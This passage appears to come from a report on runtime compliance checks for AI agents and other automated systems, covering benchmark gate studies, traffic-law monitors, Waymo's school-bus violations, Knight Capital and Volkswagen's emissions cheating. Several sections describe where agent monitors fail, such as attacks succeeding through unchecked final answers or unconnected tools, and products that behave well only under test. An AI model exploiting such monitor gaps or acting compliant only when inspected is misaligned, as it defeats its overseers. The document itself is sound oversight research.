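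Commercial products combine several of these methods. Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?*, from November 2026, describes a policy engine that uses fixed rules, classifiers and language models' judgements. A dashboard shows whether a company's agents follow its policies on matters such as approved models, permitted tools and safety filters. An agent could follow all of these policies and still call a debtor more often than the law allows. The product can also restrict which network addresses an agent may contact, which helps to stop it from bypassing a legal check.

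Most of these systems enforce company policies, which a company can adapt to the software, for example by defining "confirmed" as a typed "yes". Yu and colleagues tested a rule that let a workplace chat agent write only to people and channels the user had named. The rule stopped every attack, but completion of ordinary tasks fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. A company would probably abandon that rule, but it couldn't if a statute required it.

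Legal facts are also harder to find. An airline's database contains the fare class and booking time that decide whether its policy allows a cancellation, but a debt collector's database may not show where a consumer is today, and no database can establish whether someone gave consent freely. A statute's exceptions may be missing from the clause a firm encodes. For example, C-Trace's erasure condition forbids every later disclosure, although the GDPR makes exceptions for purposes such as meeting a legal obligation. Kahani and colleagues suggest adding these exceptions for each purpose.

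### Gates on τ²-bench

Much of the evidence on whether gates help comes from τ²-bench, a public set of simulated customer-service conversations with written company policies. Three studies from 2026 used deterministic checks as gates. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed correctly without and with gates.

| Study | Source of the rules | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reason Less, Verify More* | Written by hand | 29.6% → 42.0% | 62.5% → 57.8% |
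| Yu and colleagues | Compiled from the policy with a language model's help | 39.2% → 47.6% | 52.4% → 50.2% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Translated from the policy into logical rules | 74.7% → 81.5% | 86.3% → 87.4% |

The studies used different models, so only the changes within each row are comparable. *Reason Less, Verify More* found the airline gain again in a second set of runs, where it was 12.3 percentage points. The retail result in that study covers only eight tasks and could be due to chance. Yu and colleagues' gains and losses on single attempts could also be due to chance, but their airline agent became significantly better at completing the same task two, three or four times in a row.

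Blocking can raise these scores because an agent fails the benchmark's tasks if it leaves the database in the wrong state. The airline's tools will cancel a non-refundable booking if the agent requests it. A gate blocks the cancellation and lets the agent try again. Gates help less in retail, where many of the tools already reject forbidden requests. The gain from blocking may not carry over to legal duties, since an unlawful call to a debtor may well bring in money.

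Gates also vary a lot in quality. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, the cancellation gate was right all 161 times it blocked a call, while the baggage gate was right in only 2 of 42 cases. A deployer that looked only at the overall improvement would have kept the baggage gate.

The gates in Im's experiments, which had no significant effect, ran on the same benchmark but were model-based. GPT-4.1-mini judged each proposed database change from the latest 20 messages of the conversation, cut to 800 characters each, or from only eight messages if the total was too long. In one retail conversation, the information that an order was still pending began at character 950 of a tool result, so it was cut off. Without it, the gate rejected a valid change five times, and the system ended the conversation.

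The retail gates also had little to prevent. Without gates, agents made a forbidden change in only 0.8% of retail conversations, compared with 19.3% of airline ones. Im didn't repair the gates and repeat the test, so it is unclear how much of the result came from the missing evidence. The study is a good reason to distrust a gate that works from a summary, but it provides little evidence about code that reads the database directly.

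The choice of evaluator can also hide a gate's effect. The benchmark marked 1,007 of Im's 2,160 conversations as failures, and the model judge described earlier passed 929 of those. A firm that relied on this judge would see few failures for a gate to fix. Human review was difficult too. In a sample of 120 conversations, two people who read the same policy initially agreed only 65% of the time on whether the agent had complied.

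### Gaps in what a check can see

A gate on tool calls doesn't control what an agent says. NOMOS doesn't cover speech, and in one of FORGE's tests the remaining successful attacks worked through the agent's final written answer, which the monitor didn't check. C-Trace checks replies, but on a telephone call a check has to finish before the agent speaks, because a spoken threat can't be taken back. FORGE also misses actions that use software its developers haven't connected to it, such as a direct network connection.

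The software can also misinterpret the information it does have. In one run by Yu and colleagues, a user asked the agent to delete file 11, and the gate blocked the deletion. The agent then tried to delete file 1. The gate allowed this because the user's message contained a numbered list, and the gate treated the list number "1" as a request for that file.

Replaying old conversations through new rules can reveal some of these errors before they cause harm. When Yu and colleagues did this for a telephone company, a rule about overdue bills would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in conversations that had gone well. The translation had reversed the rule, so it blocked payment requests when a bill was overdue. Replay takes little effort and is good at finding false alarms, but it won't reveal a violation that nobody noticed at the time.

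Blocking an action can break the law if the firm has a duty to act. The bank in the C-Trace tests must collect identity documents under anti-money-laundering rules. If the software labels that request "support" instead of "identity check", the data minimisation condition will block it. C-Trace also has no condition that detects a failure to act. Its erasure condition tests whether the agent stops disclosing a person's details, but not whether anyone deleted them. A duty to act needs a separate check with a deadline, which alerts a person while there is still time to comply.

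Someone also has to decide in advance what happens when a fact is missing or the check fails. The existing systems handle this differently.

| System | Problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| *Reason Less, Verify More* | A gate crashes | The call goes ahead, and the software logs the error |
| NOMOS | A fact is missing from a rule that allows an action only under a condition | The gate blocks the call |
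| NOMOS | A fact is missing from a rule that forbids an action under a condition | The call goes ahead |
| FORGE | No rule allows or forbids the action | The deployer's default applies |
| C-Trace | The type of data is unclear | Kahani and colleagues advise blocking, especially for high-risk data |

The wording of a rule can determine what happens when data is missing. Suppose a debt collector's rule is "do not text consumers who have asked us to stop". If the list of those consumers fails to load, the software finds no request to stop and sends the text. If the rule is instead "text only if today's list has loaded and the number is not on it", the same failure blocks the text. This is usually better because a late text about a debt does little harm.

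Blocking a notice that the law requires by a certain date may be as bad as sending it wrongly, so the software should pass the case to a person and show the deadline. If the checking system goes down, the firm can queue ordinary messages and have staff send urgent notices by hand.

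## Traffic law in automated vehicles

Engineers were turning traffic law into software before anyone built agents on language models, and driverless taxis now have to obey that law on public roads. Checking a car's actions is harder than checking emails, because dozens of rules apply at once on a motorway and the software can't wait for a lawyer to review a manoeuvre. Blocking every doubtful action isn't safe or lawful either, since German law, for example, forbids stopping on a motorway.

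### From a sentence to a distance in metres

The German road traffic regulation (StVO) requires drivers to keep far enough behind another vehicle to "pull up safely even if it suddenly slows down or stops". Albert Rizaldi and colleagues encode such rules in two steps in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (2017). They first write each rule's structure in logic, leaving terms like "safe distance" undefined, and then define those terms using positions, speeds and accelerations.

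The logic is usually linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "not" and "if". The symbol □ means "at every moment", and U means "until". *SanDRA* (2025) uses this kind of logic to check driving decisions proposed by a language model, because a model might misread rules that appear only in its prompt. The distance rule looks like this:

```
□ ( precedes(other, car) → keeps_safe_distance(car, other) )
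```

The second step needs a number. If the vehicle in front brakes as hard as it can, the car behind must stop before reaching it. The minimum gap is

*d* = *v*² / 2*a* − *u*² / 2*b* + *v* × *t*

where *v* is the speed of the car behind, *a* its braking and *t* its reaction time, while *u* and *b* are the speed and braking of the vehicle in front. If the car travels at 35 m/s (126 km/h), the vehicle in front at 25 m/s, both can brake at 8 m/s² and the reaction takes one second, the gap must be 76.6 − 39.1 + 35 = 72.5 metres.

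The StVO specifies neither the braking rate nor the reaction time, and both greatly affect the required gap. The table shows this gap when both vehicles travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and the one in front can brake at 8 m/s².

| Assumption about the car behind | Required gap |
|---|---|
| Reacts in 1 second, brakes at 8 m/s² | 30 m |
| Reacts in 0.3 seconds, brakes at 8 m/s² | 9 m |
| Reacts in 1 second, brakes at 6 m/s² | 49 m |
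| Speeds up at 2 m/s² for 1 second, then brakes at 6 m/s² | 60 m |

The last row follows the more cautious definition in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), from the company Mobileye. The second row shows that a physically sound definition can permit illegal driving. A computer with fast reactions could satisfy the formula at 9 metres, but at this speed German fines for tailgating start below 27 metres.

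The formula can also get the physics wrong, because it compares only where the two vehicles stop. Suppose a car at 24 m/s is following a lorry at 20 m/s. The lorry brakes as hard as it can, at 4 m/s², and one second later the car reacts and brakes at 8 m/s². The formula gives a safe distance of 10 metres. With that gap, the car would hit the lorry in under two seconds, while both were still moving. It needs 14 metres. Errors like this are a good reason to use Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Rizaldi and colleagues used it to prove that their definition of a safe distance was correct, and to generate a monitor's code from verified definitions.

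A proof can't show that the distance rule has the right exceptions. When another car cuts in, the gap shrinks through no fault of the driver behind. Maierhofer and colleagues wrote a wider set of German motorway rules in temporal logic in 2020 and tested them on recorded motorway traffic. They suspend the distance rule for a short time after a cut-in. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) applies the rule at every moment.

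### Vague words, courtesy and solid lines

Court decisions settle some of the vague terms. The StVO allows overtaking only at a "substantially higher" speed, and a German court set the minimum difference for lorries at 10 km/h. Esterle and colleagues found no figure for cars, so they used 10 km/h for them too. Courts can also define a term differently than a coder would expect. Rizaldi and colleagues took overtaking to mean changing lane, passing and moving back, but the courts count passing alone as overtaking.

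Other terms have no official numerical definition. For example, drivers may pass on the right in dense traffic, which Esterle and colleagues defined as eight or more vehicles within 20 metres. Under that definition, passing on the right becomes illegal when the number of vehicles drops from eight to seven.

In a German project, a carmaker, a law firm and a software company formalised 111 StVO rules for motorway driving, according to *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023). Instead of choosing a single cut-off, they wrote each rule in two versions, one that detects clear compliance and one that detects clear violations. For a car at 108 km/h, for example, a gap over 60 metres might count as clearly lawful and one under 27 metres as clearly unlawful. Conduct that meets neither test stays undecided, which reflects the open texture of the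 legal term. A car's planning software can aim to satisfy the compliance version, while an investigator who wants to prove an offence can use the violation version.

Priority is harder to encode because it can depend on what other drivers are willing to do. Where a lane ends, the zip rule in German law requires drivers in the continuing lane to let the others in alternately, one at a time. A driver may not force a merge if someone refuses to give way. The StVO doesn't specify whether this rule is an exception to the right of way that motorway traffic has over traffic joining it, so Esterle and colleagues regard the two as contradictory. They coded the zip rule and postponed right of way.

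Under the StVO, drivers must also give up their priority when the traffic situation requires it. Other road users may rely on a driver yielding only after reaching an understanding with that driver. People do this with a nod or a wave, so a driverless car has to recognise the gesture and find some way to answer it.

Drivers sometimes have good reason to break a rule. If a delivery van blocks a lane beside a solid white line, a car that never crosses the line will wait behind the van until it moves. British law lists exceptions. If the way is clear, a driver may cross a solid line to pass a stationary vehicle, or a slow bicycle, horse or road maintenance vehicle. A programmer can encode these exceptions, but the software still has to tell a parked van from one waiting at a red light.

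German law instead requires escalation to a person. When an autonomous vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must suggest a manoeuvre to a "technical supervisor", who can approve it remotely. This covers obstructions that legislators did not foresee, but the supervisor has to understand the scene correctly from what the vehicle sends.

### Watching how people drive

Formal rules also let researchers measure how well human drivers obey the law. Esterle and colleagues checked recordings of merging traffic in Germany and China against their rules. Drivers were too close to the vehicle ahead about 8% of the time in the German recording and 4% in the Chinese one. Roughly a quarter of lane changes left too little room for the vehicle behind. Only about 1% of vehicles in the German recording and just over 2% in the Chinese one broke the zip rule.

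The distance figures probably overstate bad driving, since the rule had no exception for cut-ins, which are common in merging traffic. They also depend on the assumed reaction time of one second. Rizaldi and colleagues found far fewer violations in earlier work that left out reaction time.

A monitor inside a vehicle has to check compliance while the vehicle moves. *No driver, No Regulation?* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor for Chinese traffic law that saves computing time by checking a rule only when the situation triggers it. For instance, it doesn't check a rule on lane changes while the car stays in its lane. The team tested the monitor on recordings of Chinese drivers and later in a real vehicle, where it ran fast enough to keep up with the driving.

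Yu, Zhao and colleagues use data on how people drive to find cut-offs for ambiguous rules. A car that follows these cut-offs fits in with the traffic around it, but the method can turn a common offence into the standard. If a quarter of lane changes are too close, a cut-off that passes nearly all lane changes would approve conduct that the law forbids. Driving data is better evidence for the meaning of a term like "impede the flow of traffic", which depends on what other drivers are doing, than for the size of a safety margin.

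### Waymo and the school buses

The best-documented failure of an automated vehicle to obey a traffic rule concerns a rule with hardly any vague terms. In Texas, a driver who meets a school bus that has stopped for students and is showing its signals must stop before reaching it. The driver may go on only when the bus moves off, the bus driver signals to proceed, or the signals go off. Leaving aside an exception for divided roads, the rule fits in one line:

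```
□ ( meets_signalling_bus(car, bus) → ( ¬passes(car, bus) U released(bus) ) )
```

Cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, often stopped for school buses but started moving again before the law allowed. In Atlanta on 22 September 2025, one stopped beside a school bus, then drove around its front and down its left side, past the extended stop arm and near children who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation on 17 October, which it describes in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

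Waymo gave its explanation in the recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had a feature to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. An August 2025 release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way.

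The software had a response to stopped school buses, but a less important aim could override it. A change to the prediction software caused the fault without any change to that response. A deployer should therefore rerun its legal tests after every update, even those that seem unrelated to the law. A separate hard block on passing a signalling bus might also have contained the fault.

Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. By then, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving during student pickup and drop-off. Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it would. In January the district was still asking and had counted 24 violations, some after the fix, according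 to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

One of the January cases had a different cause. On the morning of the 12th, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, gives this account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

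The car escalated the case to a worker, as a cautious design should, but the worker got a plain fact wrong. A hard block that relied on the worker's answer for the state of the signals would not have helped. Letting the answer "no" release the car only if the camera data confirmed it would have been safer, though it would have caused some needless waiting. The NTSB is also investigating another Waymo car that passed an Austin school bus on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

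On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to the Reuters story in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The fix therefore did not end the violations, but it may have made them rarer. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months and the period after the fix was much longer, so most incidents could fall in that later period even at a lower weekly rate. Outsiders can't calculate the rate because the total is confidential in NHTSA's document.

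Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires a camera or a witness. Incidents per thousand encounters with signalling buses, before and after the fix, would be much better evidence, and Waymo presumably has the data to calculate them.

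### Who answers for the offence

Traffic law normally punishes the driver, and a driverless car has none. Legislators have moved the responsibility to different places.

| Place | Who answers for the driving | What can follow | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | The company that obtained authorisation for the vehicle, or a licensed operator | Compliance notices, fines, loss of authorisation | Act passed in 2024, with the full regime planned for the second half of 2027 |
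| Germany | The keeper, for damage; the keeper, manufacturer and technical supervisor, for their own duties | Compensation, fines, loss of the operating permit | In force since 2021 |
| California | The manufacturer | A notice of noncompliance, or limits on its permit | Notices since 1 July 2026 |
| Texas | The owner of the driving system | An ordinary traffic citation | In force |

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a person in the driving seat of an authorised car is a "user-in-charge". That person can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, but must take over when the car issues a valid request, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. To get a car authorised, a company must show that it can drive safely and legally. The Act defines driving legally as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence, so it allows for even an authorised car sometimes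 breaking the law. The Act's safety principles must aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers, so the conduct of the other five vehicles in Austin would not excuse the sixth.

Germany divides the duties among more parties. The keeper, usually the owner or fleet operator, must compensate victims even without being at fault, as with any other car, so a victim can claim without proving which line of code failed. The keeper must also maintain the vehicle and provide the technical supervisor, who has to assess the manoeuvres the vehicle suggests and can switch it off. It is less clear who should be fined when the vehicle runs a red light even though everyone with a duty has fulfilled it.

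A fine for each offence is a weak incentive for a large company. Bot Mutiny, drawing on Reuters, puts the Austin tickets at $300 each, so 24 of them would come to $7,200. One software fault can cause the same offence in thousands of cars, so finding the fault is more important to a regulator than collecting the fines.

California's new system is closer to that aim. Since July, police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic rule have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", and the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026). Critics dislike that the notice carries no fine, the motoring site Wheelfront reports. But each notice creates a record, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can restrict a company's permit over a pattern of offences.

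In November 2026, after incidents in construction zones, the DMV used its power over permits to bar Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard", as Kelety (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo had already recalled its software in June because its cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed. The company restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy, according to a notice from NHTSA. After the ban, Waymo suspended freeway driving across the United States, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order had no force, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

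## Where regulators already rely on checks run by the regulated firm

Waymo's regulators learned about illegal manoeuvres after the cars had made them. On a stock exchange that would be too late, because computers can send thousands more orders after a bad one before anybody looks. US law therefore requires brokers to check orders themselves before they reach the market. This is a close precedent for a runtime check on an agent, and one failure of these broker checks is unusually well documented.

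### The market access rule

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010. The rule applies to brokers that can send orders straight to an exchange, including orders from customers who trade under the broker's identifier. Some brokers had been giving customers "naked" access, with no checks on their orders, and trusting them to have their own controls. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty program that places 1,000 orders a second, for an average of 300 shares at $20 each. If nobody noticed for two minutes, it would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

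The rule requires controls that stop several kinds of order.

| Order to stop | Who decides where the line is |
|---|---|
| One that would exceed a credit or capital limit | The broker sets the limit in advance. |
| One that looks like a mistake, because of its price or size or because it duplicates another | The broker chooses the test. |
| One that fails a legal precondition, such as having located shares to borrow before selling them short | Other regulations |
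| One for a security that the broker or customer may not trade | Other regulations and the broker's own lists |

The broker must also keep unauthorised people out of its trading systems and send its surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades. The controls must be "reasonably designed", so the rule as a whole is a standard, even though many of the software's tests are simple numerical ones.

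The rule is stricter about who runs the checks. They must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", and the broker can't rely on a customer's assurance instead. A broker can hand particular checks to a customer only if the customer is also a registered broker and is better placed to run them. For regulatory checks, SEC staff added in 2014 that this customer must not be trading for its own account, according to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*. The rule is this strict because the broker is liable for all trading under its identifier, much as a deployer is normally liable for its agent.

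The broker must review at least once a year whether the controls work, following a written procedure and keeping a record. Its chief executive must also certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. FINRA, the industry body that supervises brokers, says in its guidance *Market Access Rule* that this certification is based on periodic testing. The rule doesn't require an outside reviewer, although the SEC and FINRA can examine the broker.

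### Knight Capital

Knight Capital Americas handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, an error in its order router cost the firm more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, traces the error back nine years.

The router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old feature called Power Peg had once done this, and a counter stopped it once it had bought or sold enough shares. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and never tested whether Power Peg still worked.

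In late July 2012 Knight installed new router code for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The code reused a flag that used to switch on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to only seven of the eight servers. Nobody noticed the mistake, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check.

When trading began, the seven updated servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' requests. The router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. Knight's engineers looked for the cause while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven updated servers, which made Power Peg run on those as well.

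Knight did have controls, but none of them could stop the router.

| Control or warning | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Checks for mistaken orders in three other systems | Orders passed through these systems before they reached the router, where the fault was. |
| A cap on how far an order's price could be from the market price | It allowed differences of up to 9.5% and didn't cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had. |
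| A $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected | Nobody had connected the limit to software that could block orders. |
| A screen that showed the firm's positions | It showed trades only after they happened, fell behind when trading was heavy, sent no alerts and didn't display the limits. |
| 97 automatic emails before the market opened, naming the router and the error "Power Peg disabled" | Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. |

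The first row matters most for anyone building checks for agents. A deployer that checks an agent's written plan but not the tool calls that follow creates the same gap. The SEC pointed out that Knight could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. That comparison can be made without knowing what caused the fault, and it would have raised an alarm very quickly because 212 orders went in and millions came out.

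Knight had assessed itself against the rule and concluded that it complied. Its compliance department had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Staff disagreed about whether some of the later reviews required them to evaluate the controls or only to confirm that they existed. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when another trading desk used leftover test data by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but didn't ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders too.

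The chief executive's certificate of March 2012 was also defective. Because of a drafting error, it certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. Eight senior employees had signed a supporting report with a similar error. The SEC treated the certificate's wording as a violation, although correct wording would not have fixed the router. It is more worrying that the chief executive and all eight employees sincerely believed that Knight complied, yet their signatures were very little evidence that it did.

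Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. Knight paid the consultant but couldn't dismiss them without SEC staff's approval. The staff received the consultant's report at the same time as Knight. If Knight objected to a recommendation and couldn't agree on an alternative with the consultant, it had to accept the original recommendation. The consultant couldn't take other work from Knight for two years afterwards.

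The penalty was less than 3% of what the accident cost Knight, so the firm had a strong financial reason to find the gap in its controls, but it still missed it. A debt collector whose agent calls too often has a weaker reason to find the problem, because most of the harm falls on consumers. Outside scrutiny therefore matters more for the debt collector. In Knight's case that scrutiny came late. The SEC dated the violation from July 2011, when brokers first had to comply, but brought its case only after the accident.

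### Shared code for regulatory reports

Knight wrote its own controls and decided for itself whether they met the rule. Financial regulators have also tried the opposite approach, in which someone writes a rule as code once and every firm runs the same version. They tried it on the reports that firms must file about their business. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) alone receives 500,000 scheduled reports a year, according to its *Digital regulatory reporting*.

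The FCA's *Digital Regulatory Reporting Pilot Phase 1 Report* describes a prototype that the FCA and the Bank of England built with six banks and building societies in 2018. They coded two rules. One limits loans above 4.5 times the borrower's income to 15% of the mortgages a lender sells, and the other requires a bank's core capital to be at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets. The regulator's computer sent the code to the firms' computers, which ran it on invented data. For these compliance checks, the firms' computers sent back only the result.

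Both rules are highly numerical, but the team found that many instructions meant to be unambiguous lack the detail that code needs, so people have to fill the gaps with their own assumptions. Some rules also depend on a firm's situation, which makes a single official interpretation unsuitable. The team did not settle what legal basis the code would have or who would be liable for errors. The Bank of England's *Digital Regulatory Reporting Phase 2* mentions a plan to review the legal questions jointly with the FCA.

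A second pilot examined the costs in 2019. The table shows its estimates for a large firm's mortgage reporting, taken from the FCA's *Digital Regulatory Reporting Phase 2 Viability Assessment*. The last column doesn't add up exactly because the figures are rounded.

| Annual cost | Current system | Shared code |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the rules | £170,000 | £60,000 |
| Preparing the data | £320,000 | £330,000 |
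| Producing the reports | £440,000 | £220,000 |
| Sending reports and handling queries | £210,000 | £140,000 |
| The firm's share of a central body to run the system | None | £361,000 |
| Total | £1,140,000 | £1,118,000 |

Including the central body reduces the saving from 33% to 2%, and with that body included, a firm would still not have recovered its set-up costs after ten years. The result depends heavily on the assumptions. A firm would recover its costs by the third year if the central body could reuse existing data standards, or in seven years if the system also covered two similar kinds of report. The estimates leave out firms' technology costs and all spending by regulators.

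Interpreting the rules makes up only about 15% of the current cost, and sharing the code does not reduce the cost of preparing the data. Similarly, if debt collectors shared code for Regulation F, each would still have to establish the facts itself.

The regulators did not go on to publish their rules as code. The FCA's *PA Consulting Digital Regulatory Reporting review phase 1 and 2* summarises an independent review that advised them to wait for better tools and first write a dictionary that defines the terms in the rules precisely. The review also recommended that firms keep producing their own reports. The FCA's third phase turned to data standards. Slaughter and May's *Financial Regulation Weekly Bulletin* (2026) notes that firms were still asking for clearer reporting instructions in early 2026.

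The derivatives industry has got further, helped by its existing data standards. Its trade body, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), convenes a working group that agrees on how to interpret each set of reporting rules. ISDA then publishes that interpretation as free code. Firms can use the code to produce their reports or run it alongside their own software to find discrepancies. ISDA's *DRR InfoHub* (2023, since updated) lists amended rules in Australia, Canada, the EU, Hong Kong, Japan, Singapore, the UK and the United States.

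In a study with the consultancy Capgemini, ISDA (2025) interviewed firms that had adopted the code. Four organisations were using it, including JP Morgan and BNP Paribas, and 15 more were running trials. Implementation typically took 12 to 21 months. Some firms reported savings of up to 50%, and one reused 92% of its existing code when Canada's rules changed. Early adopters reported these figures themselves, and ISDA, which published them, promotes the code, but unlike the British estimates, the figures come from live systems.

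The study also reports that the bodies collecting the reports accepted 100% of one bank's submissions in Singapore and 98.2% of another's in the EU. Acceptance does not prove that a report is correct, because a report that is complete and in the right format can be accepted even if the working group misread the rule behind one of its fields.

Regulators have mostly not endorsed the shared reading as correct. ISDA calls it a "golden source", but an industry committee agrees on it. Firms that adopt the code still have their own lawyers approve the interpretations, and their compliance staff look for points where the firm disagrees. ISDA expects the code to reduce penalties for faulty reporting by making reports more accurate. ISDA (2025) put those penalties at more than $285 million worldwide so far. A firm that follows the code and turns out to be wrong has no immunity.

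Ontario and South Africa are moving closer to official acceptance of ISDA's code. The Ontario Securities Commission is reviewing the code for the current Canadian technical manual and coding the next version with ISDA, aiming to finish in time for testing in April 2027. In South Africa, Strate, the only body licensed to collect derivatives reports, will publish the reporting rules as ISDA code before reporting begins. Official review will matter more if AI writes the code. ISDA is developing agents that turn rule changes into code, according to Mondo Visione's *ISDA Animation* (2026). A mistake in shared code reaches every firm that uses it.

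### Volkswagen's emissions software

Even with a precise rule and an accurate measurement, a test can't show that a product complies in normal use if the product behaves differently during the test. Carmakers selling in the United States run most of the required emissions tests themselves and submit the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In the laboratory, a car follows a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers, which makes the test repeatable but also easy to recognise.

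Volkswagen exploited this in its diesel cars, according to a notice of violation the EPA issued on 18 September 2015. Software in the cars monitored the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When these readings matched an emissions test, the car used its full emissions controls. On the road, it reduced them and emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The notice covered about 482,000 cars, the oldest from the 2009 model year, and Volkswagen later put the number worldwide at about 11 million.

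Engineers at West Virginia University, working for the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, found the problem by putting portable instruments in three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. In 2014 they reported that two Volkswagens had emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the limit on the road, though both met it in the laboratory. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but California's air regulator retested them and found they still emitted too much. Volkswagen admitted the deception only when regulators were withholding approval for its 2016 models. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

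Hernandez Delgado's worry about "performative compliance" in AI agents is therefore an old one, and a product doesn't have to be intelligent to raise it, since a few sensor readings were enough. A runtime check works during ordinary use, but a firm that controls it could still make it strict for accounts it recognises as an inspector's and lenient for everyone else. An inspector can guard against this by choosing real cases from the firm's records or by using test cases that the software can't distinguish from ordinary business.

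### Auditors in Gujarat

Outside testers also need a reason to report what they find. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants must have a yearly environmental audit by a private firm, and under the ordinary system each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system, randomly assigning about half of 473 plants to it for two years.

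| | Ordinary audits | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose. | The researchers assigned auditors at random. |
| Payment | The plant paid a fee it had negotiated. | A central fund paid a fixed fee. |
| Rechecks | None as a matter of routine | Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random sample of the measurements. |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay depended partly on how closely reports matched the rechecks. |

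The ordinary audits were very unreliable. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent measurements put the share at 59%. Many of the reported values were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from choosing more honest auditors.

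The plants then cut their emissions by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the plants that had polluted most. Those plants risked the most from an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. More truthful reports would probably have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had ignored them.

The experiment changed the choice of auditor, the payment and the rechecks together, so it can't show which mattered most. Knight's consultant is a partial comparison, since the firm paid the consultant but couldn't dismiss them for an unwelcome report. If a deployer chooses and pays the vendor that assesses its agent, and can switch vendors the next year, the arrangement is the same as the ordinary system in Gujarat.

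### Conditions for relying on a firm's own check

Only the Gujarat case provides experimental evidence. Knight and Volkswagen are single failures, so they show how a check can go wrong but not how often.

| Condition | Where it was present | Where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| A precise rule | The two British rules set numerical limits, and ISDA's working group agrees on one reading before anyone codes it. | Knight's staff could conclude that their controls were "reasonably designed" without considering a faulty router. |
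| Control over the check | Brokers can't rely on a customer's assurance that it checks its own orders. | Knight owned its controls, but none of them could stop the router. |
| Outside retesting | Road tests exposed Volkswagen, and rechecks kept Gujarat's auditors honest. | Before the accident, Knight's own staff carried out the reviews that found it compliant. |
| Penalties for failure | The worst polluters in Gujarat faced the harshest penalties and made the largest cuts. | Knight's fine was small beside its trading loss, so a similar fine would do little where the harm falls on others. |
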